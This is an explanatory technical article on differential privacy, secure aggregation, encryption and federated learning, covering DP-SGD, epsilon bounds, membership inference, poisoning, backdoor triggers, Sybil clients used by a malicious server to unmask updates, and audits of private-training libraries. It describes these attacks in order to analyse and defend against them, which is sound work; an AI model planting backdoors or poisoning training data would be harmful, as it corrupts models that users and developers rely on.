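# Security risks and failure modes of differentially private, encrypted and federated model training

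## How the three methods work and who could attack them

Differential privacy, encrypted computation and federated learning train a machine-learning model while limiting who learns what about the training data. Differential privacy adds random noise during training, so that the finished model depends very little on any one person's records. Encrypted computation keeps the data unreadable to the companies whose machines process it. Federated learning leaves the data on the phones or in the hospitals that hold it and shares only updates to the model.

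Developers often combine the methods because each addresses a different leak. A model trained under full encryption can still reveal its training data when people query it, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). Someone could also corrupt the model on purpose, and hiding the data from the people who run the training does not by itself prevent that.

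### Gradient training and the DP-SGD step

A neural network uses a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input (a photo, or the words typed so far) into an output (a label, or a guess at the next word). A loss function measures how wrong the output is. The gradient of the loss has one number for each parameter, which shows whether increasing that parameter slightly would raise or lower the loss, and how quickly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains the network by averaging the gradients for a small random batch of examples, moving every parameter a little in the opposite direction, and repeating these steps thousands of times.

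Every example in the batch therefore affects the model update, and an unusual example can affect it strongly. DP-SGD is a version of the procedure that limits each example's effect and then adds noise to hide it. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) describes it as follows.

1. Sample: the program picks each example independently, with the same small probability. With 60,000 examples and a probability of 1%, a step uses about 600.
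2. Clip: it computes the gradient of each chosen example separately and shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Shorter gradients stay as they are.
3. Sum: it adds up the clipped gradients.
4. Add noise: to each coordinate of the sum it adds a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise scale that the developer chose.
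5. Update: it divides the noisy sum by 600 and moves the parameters a small step against the result.

Clipping every gradient to length C or less ensures that adding or removing one example shifts the sum by at most C. With σ = 4, the typical noise in each coordinate is four times that maximum shift. Without a limit on gradient length, nobody could say how much noise was enough. Ordinary training sometimes clips gradients too, but usually after averaging, so a single example can still dominate the average.

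### What ε and δ measure

Differential privacy is a property of a procedure, here the whole training run, and not of a particular model. Take two datasets D and D′ that are adjacent, meaning that they differ in one record. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probability of any result an attacker looks for in the output is at most e^ε times as high with a person's record in the data as without it, plus δ. The inequality also holds with the two datasets swapped. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and roughly 22,000 when ε is 10. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that analysts typically choose an ε below 1 for simple statistics, while people who train deep networks usually accept values up to 10. At an ε of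 10, the inequality alone rules out rather little, which is one of several limits on the formal guarantees.

The δ allows for a small probability that the ε guarantee fails. In the worst case, it permits a procedure that reveals each person's record with probability δ. With a million people in the dataset and a δ of 10⁻⁵, that procedure would expose ten of them on average, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below one divided by the number of records. The normally distributed noise of DP-SGD fails more gradually, because when the stated ε does not hold, a somewhat larger ε still does.

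The phrase "differ in one record" leaves two choices open, and an ε is hard to interpret unless both are stated. One is the adjacency rule. Under add-or-remove adjacency, D′ is D with one record added or removed, while under replace-one adjacency, D′ is D with one record swapped for another. Suppose the procedure sums numbers between −1 and 1. Removing a number changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing −1 with 1 changes it by 2. The same ε is therefore roughly twice as strong a guarantee under replace-one adjacency. Both Ponomareva and colleagues and the more recent *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) give this factor.

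The other choice is the protected unit, which is what counts as a record. It may be a single training example, such as one text message, or everything that one user contributed. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) warns that example-level protection can fall short when a user's examples resemble one another, because hiding any one of them leaves the rest. A developer can convert an example-level guarantee into a user-level one, but the result is much weaker. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, each user supplies at most 20 examples, and an example-level guarantee of ε = 2 with δ = 10⁻²⁴ becomes a user-level guarantee of ε = 40 with δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. An ε of 40 is almost useless, so it is better to clip and add noise per user from the start.

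Each DP-SGD step leaks a little information about the training data, and privacy accounting adds up the leaks. The simplest method sums the ε and δ of all steps, which greatly overstates the total privacy loss over a long run. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, a tighter method that tracks the probability distribution of the privacy loss instead of one worst-case number per step. For 10,000 steps with a 1% sample, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives ε ≈ 1.26. The best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same run with the same noise. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes several later methods that extend the idea to other kinds of noise.

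The guarantee covers every noisy gradient as well as the final model. The accountant treats all the gradients as public, so the same ε and δ hold against an attacker who sees the whole sequence. Later calculations on the output can't weaken the guarantee unless they use the training data again. Abadi and colleagues even allow for an attacker who controls every record except the one being protected.

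All of this assumes that the program does what the proof describes, but programs often don't. The calculation above assumes independent sampling at every step, whereas programs commonly shuffle the data and split it into batches for speed. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) calls the common pitfalls of putting the theory into practice "privacy hazards". A privacy audit tests whether a program leaks more than its stated ε and δ allow.

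### One round of federated averaging

Basic DP-SGD needs one party to hold all the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed a way to train a model when no single party holds all the data, and named it federated learning. The participants, or clients, may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. A central server coordinates them ("server" here means both the machine and the organisation that runs it).

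At the start of a round, the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains it for a few passes over its own data with ordinary SGD, then sends back either the changed parameters or just their difference from the model it received, which is its update. The server averages the results, weighting each client by its number of examples, and the average becomes the model for the next round. Averaging works because all clients start the round from the same model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models trained from different random starting points, the averaged model performed badly.

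The raw data stays with the client, but the update can reveal much of it. Many language models have parameters for each word that change only when that word occurs in the training text. Anyone who reads a phone's update can therefore list the words its owner typed by looking for the nonzero entries. McMahan and colleagues gave a version of this example and acknowledged that clients still have to trust the server to some extent.

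### Secure aggregation with three clients

The server needs only the sum of the updates and the total number of examples to compute an average. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server this sum while hiding the individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that uses random masks that cancel in the sum.

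Suppose three clients, Ann, Ben and Cleo, hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random mask: 10 for Ann and Ben, 3 for Ann and Cleo, and 20 for Ben and Cleo. In each pair, one client adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it.

- Ann sends 5 + 10 + 3 = 18.
- Ben sends 7 − 10 + 20 = 17.
- Cleo sends 9 − 3 − 20 = −14.

The server adds 18, 17 and −14 and gets 21, which is also 5 + 7 + 9. Real updates are vectors with millions of entries, and each entry gets its own masks. The arithmetic also wraps around at some large number, as hours do on a clock, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number in the range and reveals nothing about the original. Each pair of clients derives a shared secret from one client's private key and the other's public key, so they can agree on masks without a private channel. The server only passes the public keys along.

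Phones often lose their connection, which complicates the protocol. If Cleo drops out before she sends anything, the server holds 18 + 17 = 35, while Ann's and Ben's numbers sum to 12. The surplus of 23 consists of the masks 3 and 20, which Cleo's message would have cancelled. To prepare for this, the clients split their secrets into shares beforehand and give them to one another. A set number of clients can rebuild a secret together, but any smaller group learns nothing about it. Ann and Ben send the server their shares of Cleo's secrets, and the server rebuilds the masks and subtracts 23.

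But Cleo's message may only have been late. If −14 now arrives, the server can add the 23 it has just learned and recover her 9. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore had each client also add a private mask. The other clients help the server remove a client's pairwise masks if it dropped out, or its private mask if it did not, but never both. The same rule appears in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), a protocol for recordings of brain activity. The overhead is modest, since with about 16,000 clients and 17 million parameters, the 2016 protocol needed 1.98 times as much communication as sending the updates in the clear.

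### Encrypted computation and its keys

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate on numbers that stay encrypted. The data owner creates the keys, keeps the secret key and sends encrypted data to a server, which returns an encrypted result that only the key holder can decrypt. Some schemes support only addition, which is enough for summing updates. Fully homomorphic schemes support any calculation but are much slower. In federated training, the clients may share one secret key and keep it from the server, but a single client that leaks the key exposes every client's updates. Under a threshold scheme, each client instead holds a piece of the key, and several must cooperate to decrypt anything.

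Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. Typically, each party splits its input into random-looking shares, distributes them, and calculates on the shares it holds. The parties combine shares only to get the final answer. No party has a key to all the data, so secrecy depends on how many of them collude. Secure aggregation is a specialised form that calculates only a sum. Each client keeps its own private key, and the other clients hold shares of that key in case it drops out.

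A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the region's memory with keys kept inside the chip. It also signs a statement of which program the region has loaded, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. Data owners check this statement, a step called remote attestation, before they send data that only the region can decrypt. The program works on unencrypted data, so it runs far faster than it would under homomorphic encryption, but the data owners have to trust the manufacturer's hardware and the program's author.

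### Who adds the noise

Encryption and secure aggregation hide the inputs but leave the result exact. Someone still has to add noise to limit what the result reveals, and who adds it depends on whom the data owners trust.

In central differential privacy, a trusted organisation collects the raw data and adds the noise, as when a company runs DP-SGD in its data centre. The guarantee protects people from those who see the model, but does not protect them from a thief or dishonest employee who gets the data before the noise is added.

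In local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise before anything leaves its device to make any two possible inputs hard to tell apart. The client therefore does not need to trust the server. However, the noise needed to meet this strict requirement usually makes the model much less accurate.

In distributed differential privacy, each client adds a small amount of noise, and secure aggregation or a TEE ensures that the server sees only the total. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, where local privacy needs noise of size 1 on each of n clients, distributed privacy needs about 1/√n. For 10,000 clients, this is 0.01 each. Independent noise partly cancels in a sum, so the total noise is about 1 in the distributed case and about 100 in the local one. The researchers prefer the distributed arrangement wherever it is feasible, because nobody needs to see the separate updates. But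 if the server manages to isolate a client's update, noise of 0.01 is too small to protect it.

### Attacks and attackers

Two of the relevant attacks target privacy. In membership inference, the attacker determines whether a given record was in the training data. If a clinic trained the model on its HIV patients, this reveals that the person has HIV. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker recovers training data itself, such as a face or a sentence. Reconstruction from model updates instead of a finished model is usually called gradient inversion.

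Poisoning means supplying false data or false updates to change the model. NIST distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker inserts or alters training examples, from model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the parameters directly. It finds model poisoning most common in federated learning and in attacks through software suppliers. Some attackers only want the model to work badly, while others plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a road sign classifier might correctly identify every stop sign except those with a yellow sticker, and ordinary accuracy tests would miss this because the test photos contain no stickers. A backdoor attacker normally needs access to the training and later to the inputs.

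Robust aggregation rules are a common defence in federated learning. They limit the influence of outlying updates, for instance by taking a median instead of a mean. They are harder to apply when the server cannot see individual updates. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that under secure aggregation, a client can submit arbitrary erroneous parameters and the server will have difficulty detecting them.

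How much protection a method gives depends on how the attacker behaves. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious server departs from the protocol and might alter the parameters or architecture of the model it sends to clients, as the survey *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) describes. The survey also distinguishes clients that follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from clients that send falsified updates, alone or together.

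In secure aggregation, the number of clients who must cooperate before the server can remove any mask is called the threshold, and a more capable server requires a higher one. Bonawitz and colleagues needed a threshold above half of the clients against an honest-but-curious server. They put it at two thirds if the server can lie about who dropped out, and at four fifths if it can also read the memory of some clients. These figures assume that the clients themselves follow the protocol.

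A malicious server can also invent clients. If Ben and Cleo are fake clients controlled by the server, it knows their values, 7 and 9, and can subtract them from the total of 21 to get Ann's 5. Fake clients controlled by one attacker are called Sybils, and outsiders can also use them to gain more influence over the average. To stop the server from simulating clients at will, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) requires a public register of client keys in which nobody can register a key in another's name. Someone other than the server has to protect the register from tampering.

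The attack surface of a training system is every point where someone can read, alter or inject something. Ponomareva and colleagues list the points for reading: the raw data, the training set, one user's updates, intermediate models or summed gradients, the final parameters, and the model's predictions. NIST lists ways to interfere, including controlling the training data, model parameters or source code. The table below sorts both by party. Its differential-privacy column assumes central DP-SGD, and its other columns assume no added noise.

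| Party | Central DP-SGD | Plain federated learning | Federated learning with secure aggregation | Homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation or TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client (contributes data) | Sees at most the released model. Can change its own records. | Sees its own data and each model it receives. Can change its data, its local training and its update. | Sees the same. Can change the same things, and the server cannot inspect the update. | Sees its own data and any result the key holders release. Can change its data before encryption. |
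| Server (runs the training) | Sees all records and the gradients before noise. Can change everything, including the noise. | Sees every client's update. Can change the model it sends out, the choice of clients and the average. | Sees the sum and who took part. Can change the model, the choice of clients and its reports of who dropped out. | Sees encrypted data, its own shares, or traffic into and out of the TEE. Can run a different calculation unless the clients have a way to check. |
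| Outsider with the model | Sees parameters or predictions; ε and δ limit what they reveal about one unit. Can change only the inputs it submits, for instance by adding a trigger. | Sees parameters or predictions, with no formal limit on what they reveal. Can change only its inputs. | Same as plain federated learning. | Same as plain federated learning, once the key holders release the model or its answers. |
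| Hardware owner | Sees data and gradients in memory. Can change memory and stored programs. | Sees whatever its machine holds: updates on a server, raw data on a client's device. Can change what runs there. | Sees masked updates on a server, raw data on a client's device. Can change what runs there. | Sees encrypted data, one party's shares, or a TEE's encrypted memory, timing and access patterns. Can corrupt or interrupt the calculation. |
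| Software supplier | Sees whatever its code can send out, including raw records. Can weaken the clipping, the noise or the accounting. | Sees whatever its code can send out from clients or server. Can change local training or averaging. | Sees data before masking if it supplies the client program. Can weaken the random masks. | Sees data wherever its code encrypts, decrypts or runs inside a TEE. Can weaken the keys or change the program. |

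## What the proofs guarantee against inference and poisoning

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the trained model, so it limits membership inference whatever method the attacker uses. It also gives some protection against poisoning, because each poisoned record has the same limited effect. Both guarantees hold only if the program is written correctly, and both weaken quickly as ε grows or as they are applied to more records at once.

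### The limit on membership inference

The true positive rate of a membership attack is the share of actual training records that the attacker correctly calls members. The false positive rate is the share of other records that the attacker wrongly calls members. Let S be the set of trained models that lead the attacker to answer "member". The true positive rate is then P[A(D) ∈ S], where D contains the record, and the false positive rate is P[A(D′) ∈ S], where D′ does not. Putting these into the definition of differential privacy gives

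true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

*That which we call private* (2019) credits this result to Hall and colleagues. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) points out that it holds at every false positive rate, so an attacker cannot escape it by accepting fewer or more false positives. The table shows the highest true positive rate that the proof allows when δ is 0.

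| False positive rate | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 55% | 99.97% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 5.5% | 99.97% |
| 0.001% | 0.0027% | 0.055% | 3.0% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, an ε of 1 keeps the attacker close to guessing. With ε = 8, the factor e^ε is 2,981, so the formula gives a limit of 2,981%, which is above 100% and therefore restricts nothing. The 99.97% in the table comes from a second limit, obtained by applying the definition with D and D′ swapped. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) includes this limit, but it is hardly more useful. ε = 8 still restricts an attacker who needs a very low false positive rate. At a rate of 0.001%, the attacker finds at most about 3% of the members.

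Whether a 3% true positive rate is reassuring depends on the setting. Suppose an attacker screens a million people, of whom 1,000 were in a clinic's training data. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, the proof permits an attack that wrongly names about 10 people and correctly names about 30. With ε = 1, the attacker would expect to find fewer than one person from the training data at the same false positive rate.

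The guarantee also limits how certain an attacker can become that one person's data was used in training. When δ is 0, seeing the model multiplies the odds of membership by at most e^ε, according to a formula in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025). An attacker who is 50% sure before seeing the model can become at most 73% sure with ε = 1 and 99.97% sure with ε = 8. For an attacker who starts out 1% sure, the limits are 2.7% and 97%.

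A positive δ removes this cap on certainty. In the earlier example of a procedure that reveals each person's record with probability δ, anyone whose record appears was certainly in the data, however small δ is. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) therefore limits the accuracy of positive answers only outside a set of rare outcomes. Because those outcomes are rare, the attacker's average success is still bounded. For an attacker who starts at even odds, *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the largest possible gap between the true and false positive rates as (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). That is about 46 percentage points for ε = 1, and some procedures reach this limit.

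These are worst-case limits, and the attacker in the proof may know every record except the one in question. Many real attackers know much less. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers an attacker who knows a pool of records but not which half of them the developer used for training. It constructs a procedure that has no finite ε, yet this attacker is right at most two thirds of the time about whether a record was used. Changing one record can flip the procedure's output with certainty, but only someone who knows the other records can exploit this. A training procedure with a large ε can therefore protect well in practice, but the large ε doesn't prove that it does, and the protection may disappear if the attacker learns more about the rest of the data.

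### The accuracy cost of a small ε

A developer who wants a smaller ε has to add more noise, which makes the model less accurate. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves a lower bound on the noise. The proof considers one pass over data that is shuffled and divided into M batches, with each record in exactly one batch. It assumes an observer who sees every noisy update and knows the clipped gradients of everyone except one person.

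The observer can subtract what it knows from each update. If the person was absent, this leaves M samples of pure noise. If the person was present, one sample also contains their gradient, which in the worst case shifts it by 1/σ standard deviations of the noise. The observer therefore looks at the largest of the M values. With noise alone, this is typically no more than about √(2 ln M) standard deviations, so a larger shift tends to stand out.

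This gives the threshold σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M), which is about 0.29 for 390 batches. With less noise, the simple test above has a false positive rate of at most 12% and a true positive rate of at least 50%. More data lowers the threshold very little. With batches of 256, it is about 0.24 for the 1.3 million images of ImageNet and 0.17 for 5.8 billion image-text pairs. When each batch is an independent random sample instead, the same threshold applies, but the observer's guaranteed advantage is somewhat smaller.

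Meeting the threshold is necessary for strong privacy but far from sufficient. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photos, Ertan and van Dijk set σ at the threshold of 0.29 and calculated an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass through the data and at least 219 after 25 passes. The earlier accounting example used a σ of 4, about fourteen times as large.

Even so little noise reduced accuracy considerably in their experiments. After 25 passes with batches of 128, it reduced the accuracy of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 from 82.2% to 43.4%. With batches of 512, the drop was smaller, from 79.5% to 61.9%. The accuracy of a news classifier with 136 million parameters fell from 91.4% to 82.6% with batches of 128. These figures probably exaggerate the loss of accuracy, because the researchers chose most of the training settings without noise and kept them when they added it. The noisy news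 classifier was less accurate after ten passes (53.9%) than after one (74.7%), which suggests that the settings suited it badly. Ertan and van Dijk say that private learning may still be feasible. Their theorem concerns an observer who sees every update, and someone who sees only the finished model has less information.

Accuracy and privacy conflict to some extent for any method. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) studies procedures that estimate the averages of many yes-or-no attributes. When there are enough attributes relative to the number of people and the permitted error, a membership test works against any sufficiently accurate estimates. A procedure that allows such a test cannot satisfy differential privacy with a modest ε and a small δ, so a better training algorithm could not escape this limit.

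### Group privacy and poisoning

The guarantees so far concern one record, but a poisoning attacker usually controls several. The clean dataset can be turned into the poisoned one by changing one record at a time. When δ is 0, each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). Researchers call this group privacy.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) derives a limit on poisoning from the differential privacy guarantee. The attacker knows the entire training set and the learning procedure, but not the random noise, and can alter, add or delete up to k records. A cost measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, such as its distance from a target model or its error on inputs the attacker wants labelled in a particular way. If the cost is never negative, poisoning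 k records can reduce its average by a factor of at most e^(kε).

With ε = 0.5, ten poisoned records can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most 148. If clean training would produce a certain harmful model once in 10,000 runs, ten records can raise that to at most 1.5%. With a hundred records the limit is a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, so the proof no longer excludes anything. An attacker that wants to cut the loss it is trying to minimize to a hundredth must poison at least 10 records at ε = 0.5 and at least 47 at ε = 0.1.

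The formula does not include the size of the dataset. A hundred records would be a large part of a small medical study and a negligible part of a billion web pages, but for the same ε the limit is equally uninformative in both cases. This matters because an attacker can often add a hundred pages to the web.

A positive δ makes things worse. Each step along the chain multiplies the accumulated δ by e^ε and adds another δ, so after k steps it has become

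δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ten records raise δ to about 0.0023. By 23 records it exceeds 1, and the inequality holds for any procedure, private or not. Ma and colleagues also note that no attacker can reduce the average cost to zero when δ is 0, but when δ is positive the proof does not rule out doing so with a finite number of records.

These guarantees limit what the worst possible attack can achieve. Actual attacks may achieve much less, and the attacks Ma and colleagues tried fell short of the theoretical maximum.

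### Certificates for individual predictions

A user can't tell from the limit on average cost whether poisoning could have changed one particular answer. Certified defences address this by having many models vote. Suppose a developer runs private training with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0 many times on the same data, and 95% of the models label a photo as a cat. If an attacker had changed k records, the share of models with a different answer could have risen from 5% to at most 5% × e^(0.5k). For four records this limit is 37%, so "cat" would still win however the attacker changed them. For five it is 61%, so the certificate fails.

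*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) obtains tighter certificates for DP-SGD by using the smallest δ for every possible ε, rather than a single pair of ε and δ, and by treating each mixture of added and removed records separately. It also identifies a gap in earlier work by Liu and colleagues. When an attacker changes R records, several of them can land in the same batch and together shift its gradient sum by up to R times the clipping limit. The earlier analysis did not account for this, so its certificates overstated robustness.

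Certification takes a lot of computation, because estimating the vote requires training many models, and the number of cases to check grows with the number of poisoned records. The experiments used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. The work does not show that the method is computationally feasible for a large language model.

Backdoors need a stronger certificate because the attacker also alters the input when using the model. The 2026 method therefore adds noise to the input too, which protects against changes up to a fixed size. This size was 0.2 in one of the MNIST experiments. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1, so the certificate would not cover even this one-pixel trigger.

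Other training methods can also provide such guarantees without differential privacy. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train models on random samples of the data and add noise to the inputs and labels. They set separate limits on how many records the attacker corrupts, how much each input and label changes, and how large the trigger is. They assume the attacker can replace records but cannot add or delete any, so the certificate doesn't directly cover someone who uploads extra files.

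### What differential privacy does not promise

Differential privacy does not hide facts about a group. Suppose a hospital's model reveals that most people who take a certain drug have a certain illness. An outsider who knows that Ann takes the drug can guess her diagnosis. This may harm her, but the outsider would have learned almost the same thing without Ann's record, and differential privacy limits only the difference her record makes. The guarantee for a group, called group privacy, weakens as the group grows. With an ε of 0.5, the presence of a pattern that rests on a hundred records can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^50. Stronger secrecy is not available because a useful model has to learn such patterns.

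By the same calculation, the earlier example-level guarantee of ε = 2 became ε = 40 for a user with 20 examples. User-level privacy avoids this increase for everything the user contributed, but it does not cover what others contributed about them, such as their address if 20 friends each typed it once.

Differential privacy does not require a model to be accurate. A program that ignores its data and always returns the same useless model satisfies the definition with ε = 0, because its output cannot depend on anyone's record. A low ε also does not indicate how many of the original records were false. If a tenth of the training labels are wrong, differential privacy limits the effect of each one but does not identify or correct them.

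### Why local privacy makes manipulation easier

When clients add their own noise, privacy can help a poisoning attacker. Randomised response, the oldest local method, shows why. Suppose 10,000 clients answer a question with +1 for yes or −1 for no. Each client sends its true answer with probability 55% and the opposite with probability 45%, which gives an ε of about 0.2. The noise shrinks the average message to a tenth of the true average, so the server multiplies that average by ten.

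It also multiplies any false message by ten. Because an attacker can skip the randomisation, flipping 100 messages from −1 to +1 raises the estimated share of "yes" answers by ten percentage points. If 100 clients had instead changed their true answers from no to yes and followed the protocol, the estimate would have risen by one point on average.

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proves that in every accurate local protocol of a certain kind, dishonest clients can distort results more by choosing their messages freely than by lying about their data. Local privacy requires each message to be almost independent of the client's data, so large changes in the data cause only small changes in the messages. To be accurate, the server must therefore respond strongly to small changes in the messages, including those that an attacker causes. If m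 of n clients are dishonest, they can shift a result by about m/n by lying about their data, and by about m/(εn) by choosing their messages freely. The affected results include averages of gradients, which federated training depends on.

The weakness grows with the number of possible answers. If the task is to estimate how often people type each of d words, the shift becomes about m√d/(εn). With 10,000 words and ε = 1, an attacker who controls roughly 1% of the clients can make the result meaningless, ignoring constant factors. If the attacker only lied about the data and otherwise followed the protocol, the distortion would be about 1%.

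The amount of manipulation possible still depends heavily on the protocol. In the simplest extension of randomised response, each client sends one noisy bit for every word in the dictionary. For a dictionary of d words, this allows about √d times more manipulation than necessary, or 100 times more for 10,000 words. The most resistant protocols typically compress each client's report to a single bit. Filtering out suspicious messages cannot remove the remaining weakness, because dishonest messages can look just like those from honest clients with different data.

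The theorem covers protocols in which each client sends one message, with no further exchanges. It applies most naturally to a single round of averaging and does not establish what happens over a whole federated training run. However, attacks on particular local protocols have continued. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) cites attacks on the collection of key-value data, graphs, and means and variances.

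Cheu and colleagues recommend software attestation to check that clients randomise correctly, or cryptographic methods that imitate central differential privacy, such as secure multi-party computation and shuffling. In shuffling, an intermediary mixes the clients' messages so that the server can't tell who sent which. Both cryptographic methods let each client add less noise, so the server doesn't have to amplify the messages as much.

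### Secret inputs and honest inputs

Proofs for secure aggregation and encryption address a different question from those for differential privacy. Secure aggregation proofs show that the messages the server receives reveal nothing about the honest clients' inputs beyond their sum. Homomorphic encryption proofs show that someone without the secret key cannot feasibly tell encryptions of two different values apart. These proofs rely on conditions, such as a limit on how many clients collude and the difficulty of certain mathematical problems. If the conditions hold, the secrecy is much stronger than an ε of 8 provides.

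But the proofs do not guarantee that the inputs are true. In the earlier example, Ann, Ben and Cleo held 5, 7 and 9. If Cleo enters 9,000 instead, her masked message looks as random as before, the masks cancel, and the server gets 9,012. The protocol has worked as intended, but it has also hidden the number that would have exposed Cleo.

The proofs do not limit what the correct result reveals either. Suppose the server receives the total of 21 from all three clients and later a total of 12 from Ann and Ben, whose numbers have not changed. The server can subtract to get Cleo's 9, even though both sums were computed securely. Likewise, once someone decrypts a model trained under encryption, it is as open to membership inference as any other model, unless the training also added noise.

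Additional cryptography can partly check that secret inputs are honest. With a zero-knowledge proof, a client can show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Researchers have used such proofs to check that a program ran the stated private mechanism, but Cebere and colleagues caution that this does not establish that the mechanism satisfies its claimed ε. A similar proof could force Cleo to keep her number between 0 and 10, which would rule out 9,000. She could still enter 10 instead of 9, or submit a false update of a permitted length, without the server being able to detect it.

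## What audits of differentially private training software have found

Audits have found errors in many programs that claim differential privacy. Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries in 2026 and found that seven leaked more than they should. Most of the mistakes were programming errors, such as using the wrong copy of the data, rather than flaws in the mathematics.

Some auditors attack the trained model and use the attack's success to calculate a lower bound on ε. Others run the training program on two adjacent datasets and compare its internal values. Either method can refute a privacy claim but not prove one, because a different attack or pair of datasets might still reveal a leak.

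### Estimating ε from planted records

A canary is a record that an auditor plants in the training data to test whether the model reveals it. The auditor trains the model many times, flipping a coin before each run to decide whether to include the canary. An attack guesses from each trained model whether the canary was in its training data. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing* (2024) describes how auditors use the attack's success to estimate the leakage and compare that estimate with the proven limit on leakage.

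The calculation rearranges the earlier limit on membership inference to give a minimum for ε:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate).

Suppose the auditor trains 10,000 models, half of them with the canary. The attack labels the canary "present" in 2,000 of the 5,000 models trained with it (40%) and in 250 of the 5,000 trained without it (5%). If δ is negligible, ε is at least ln(40/5), or about 2.1. Chance may have inflated this estimate, so the auditor recalculates it with the least favourable rates that are statistically plausible, here about 38.6% and 5.6%, and gets a lower bound of about 1.9. This refutes a claimed ε of 1 but neither refutes nor confirms a claimed ε of 3.

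An auditor with access to the training program can insert a canary gradient directly, so the canary doesn't have to look like real data. Giving the gradient the full length C and a direction that no ordinary example shares makes the canary about as easy to detect as clipping allows.

Training thousands of models takes a lot of computation, so auditors usually work with small models, small datasets or a single training step. Even 10,000 runs cannot demonstrate a very large ε. If the attack made no mistakes, its true error rate could still be about 0.07%, so the audit could show only that ε is at least roughly 7.

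One-run audits reduce computation by planting many canaries at once. The auditor flips a separate coin for each canary, trains a single model, and counts how many coin flips the attack guesses correctly. When δ is 0, the expected share of correct guesses is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). For ε = 8 this is 99.97%, so an auditor would need about 9,000 correct guesses with no mistakes to show that ε is above 8. Auditors can get higher estimates from fewer canaries by assuming that the noise has a particular shape, usually a normal distribution.

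One-run audits can miss part of the leakage. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) trained many models because they found that one-run methods did not measure DP-SGD's leakage closely enough, even with powerful attackers.

### When the audited ε is lower than the proven one

Audits often yield an ε well below the proven one, but how to interpret this gap is debatable. Annamalai and colleagues suggest that the proof may overstate the privacy loss or the audit may be too weak to detect all of it. In the first case, developers are adding more noise than they need, which reduces accuracy. In the second, a developer who relied on the audit and reduced the noise would expose people's data.

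The proven ε seems about right for the attacker that the proof assumes. According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), Nasr and colleagues tested increasingly capable attackers in 2021, and the strongest reached the theoretical limit. That attacker can do far more than someone who has only the finished model. Researchers often have no tight proof for the weaker attacker, and Annamalai and colleagues consider audits useful for estimating the leak in such cases.

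An audited ε reflects only the attacks that the auditor tried, so it can't replace the proven ε. The gap between the two values also makes errors harder to detect. Suppose a program claims an ε of 8 and an audit finds 3. If a programming error doubled both the real leak and the audited value, the audit would find 6, and the program would still pass because 6 is below the claimed 8.

### Recording and replaying a program

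Attacks on the finished model also don't show the developer where the error is. Cebere and colleagues developed a test that does, and it takes little enough computation to run whenever someone changes the code. It checks the sensitivity assumed in the code, which is the largest amount by which one record can change a value before the program adds noise. In DP-SGD, for example, the sensitivity of the gradient sum is the clipping limit C.

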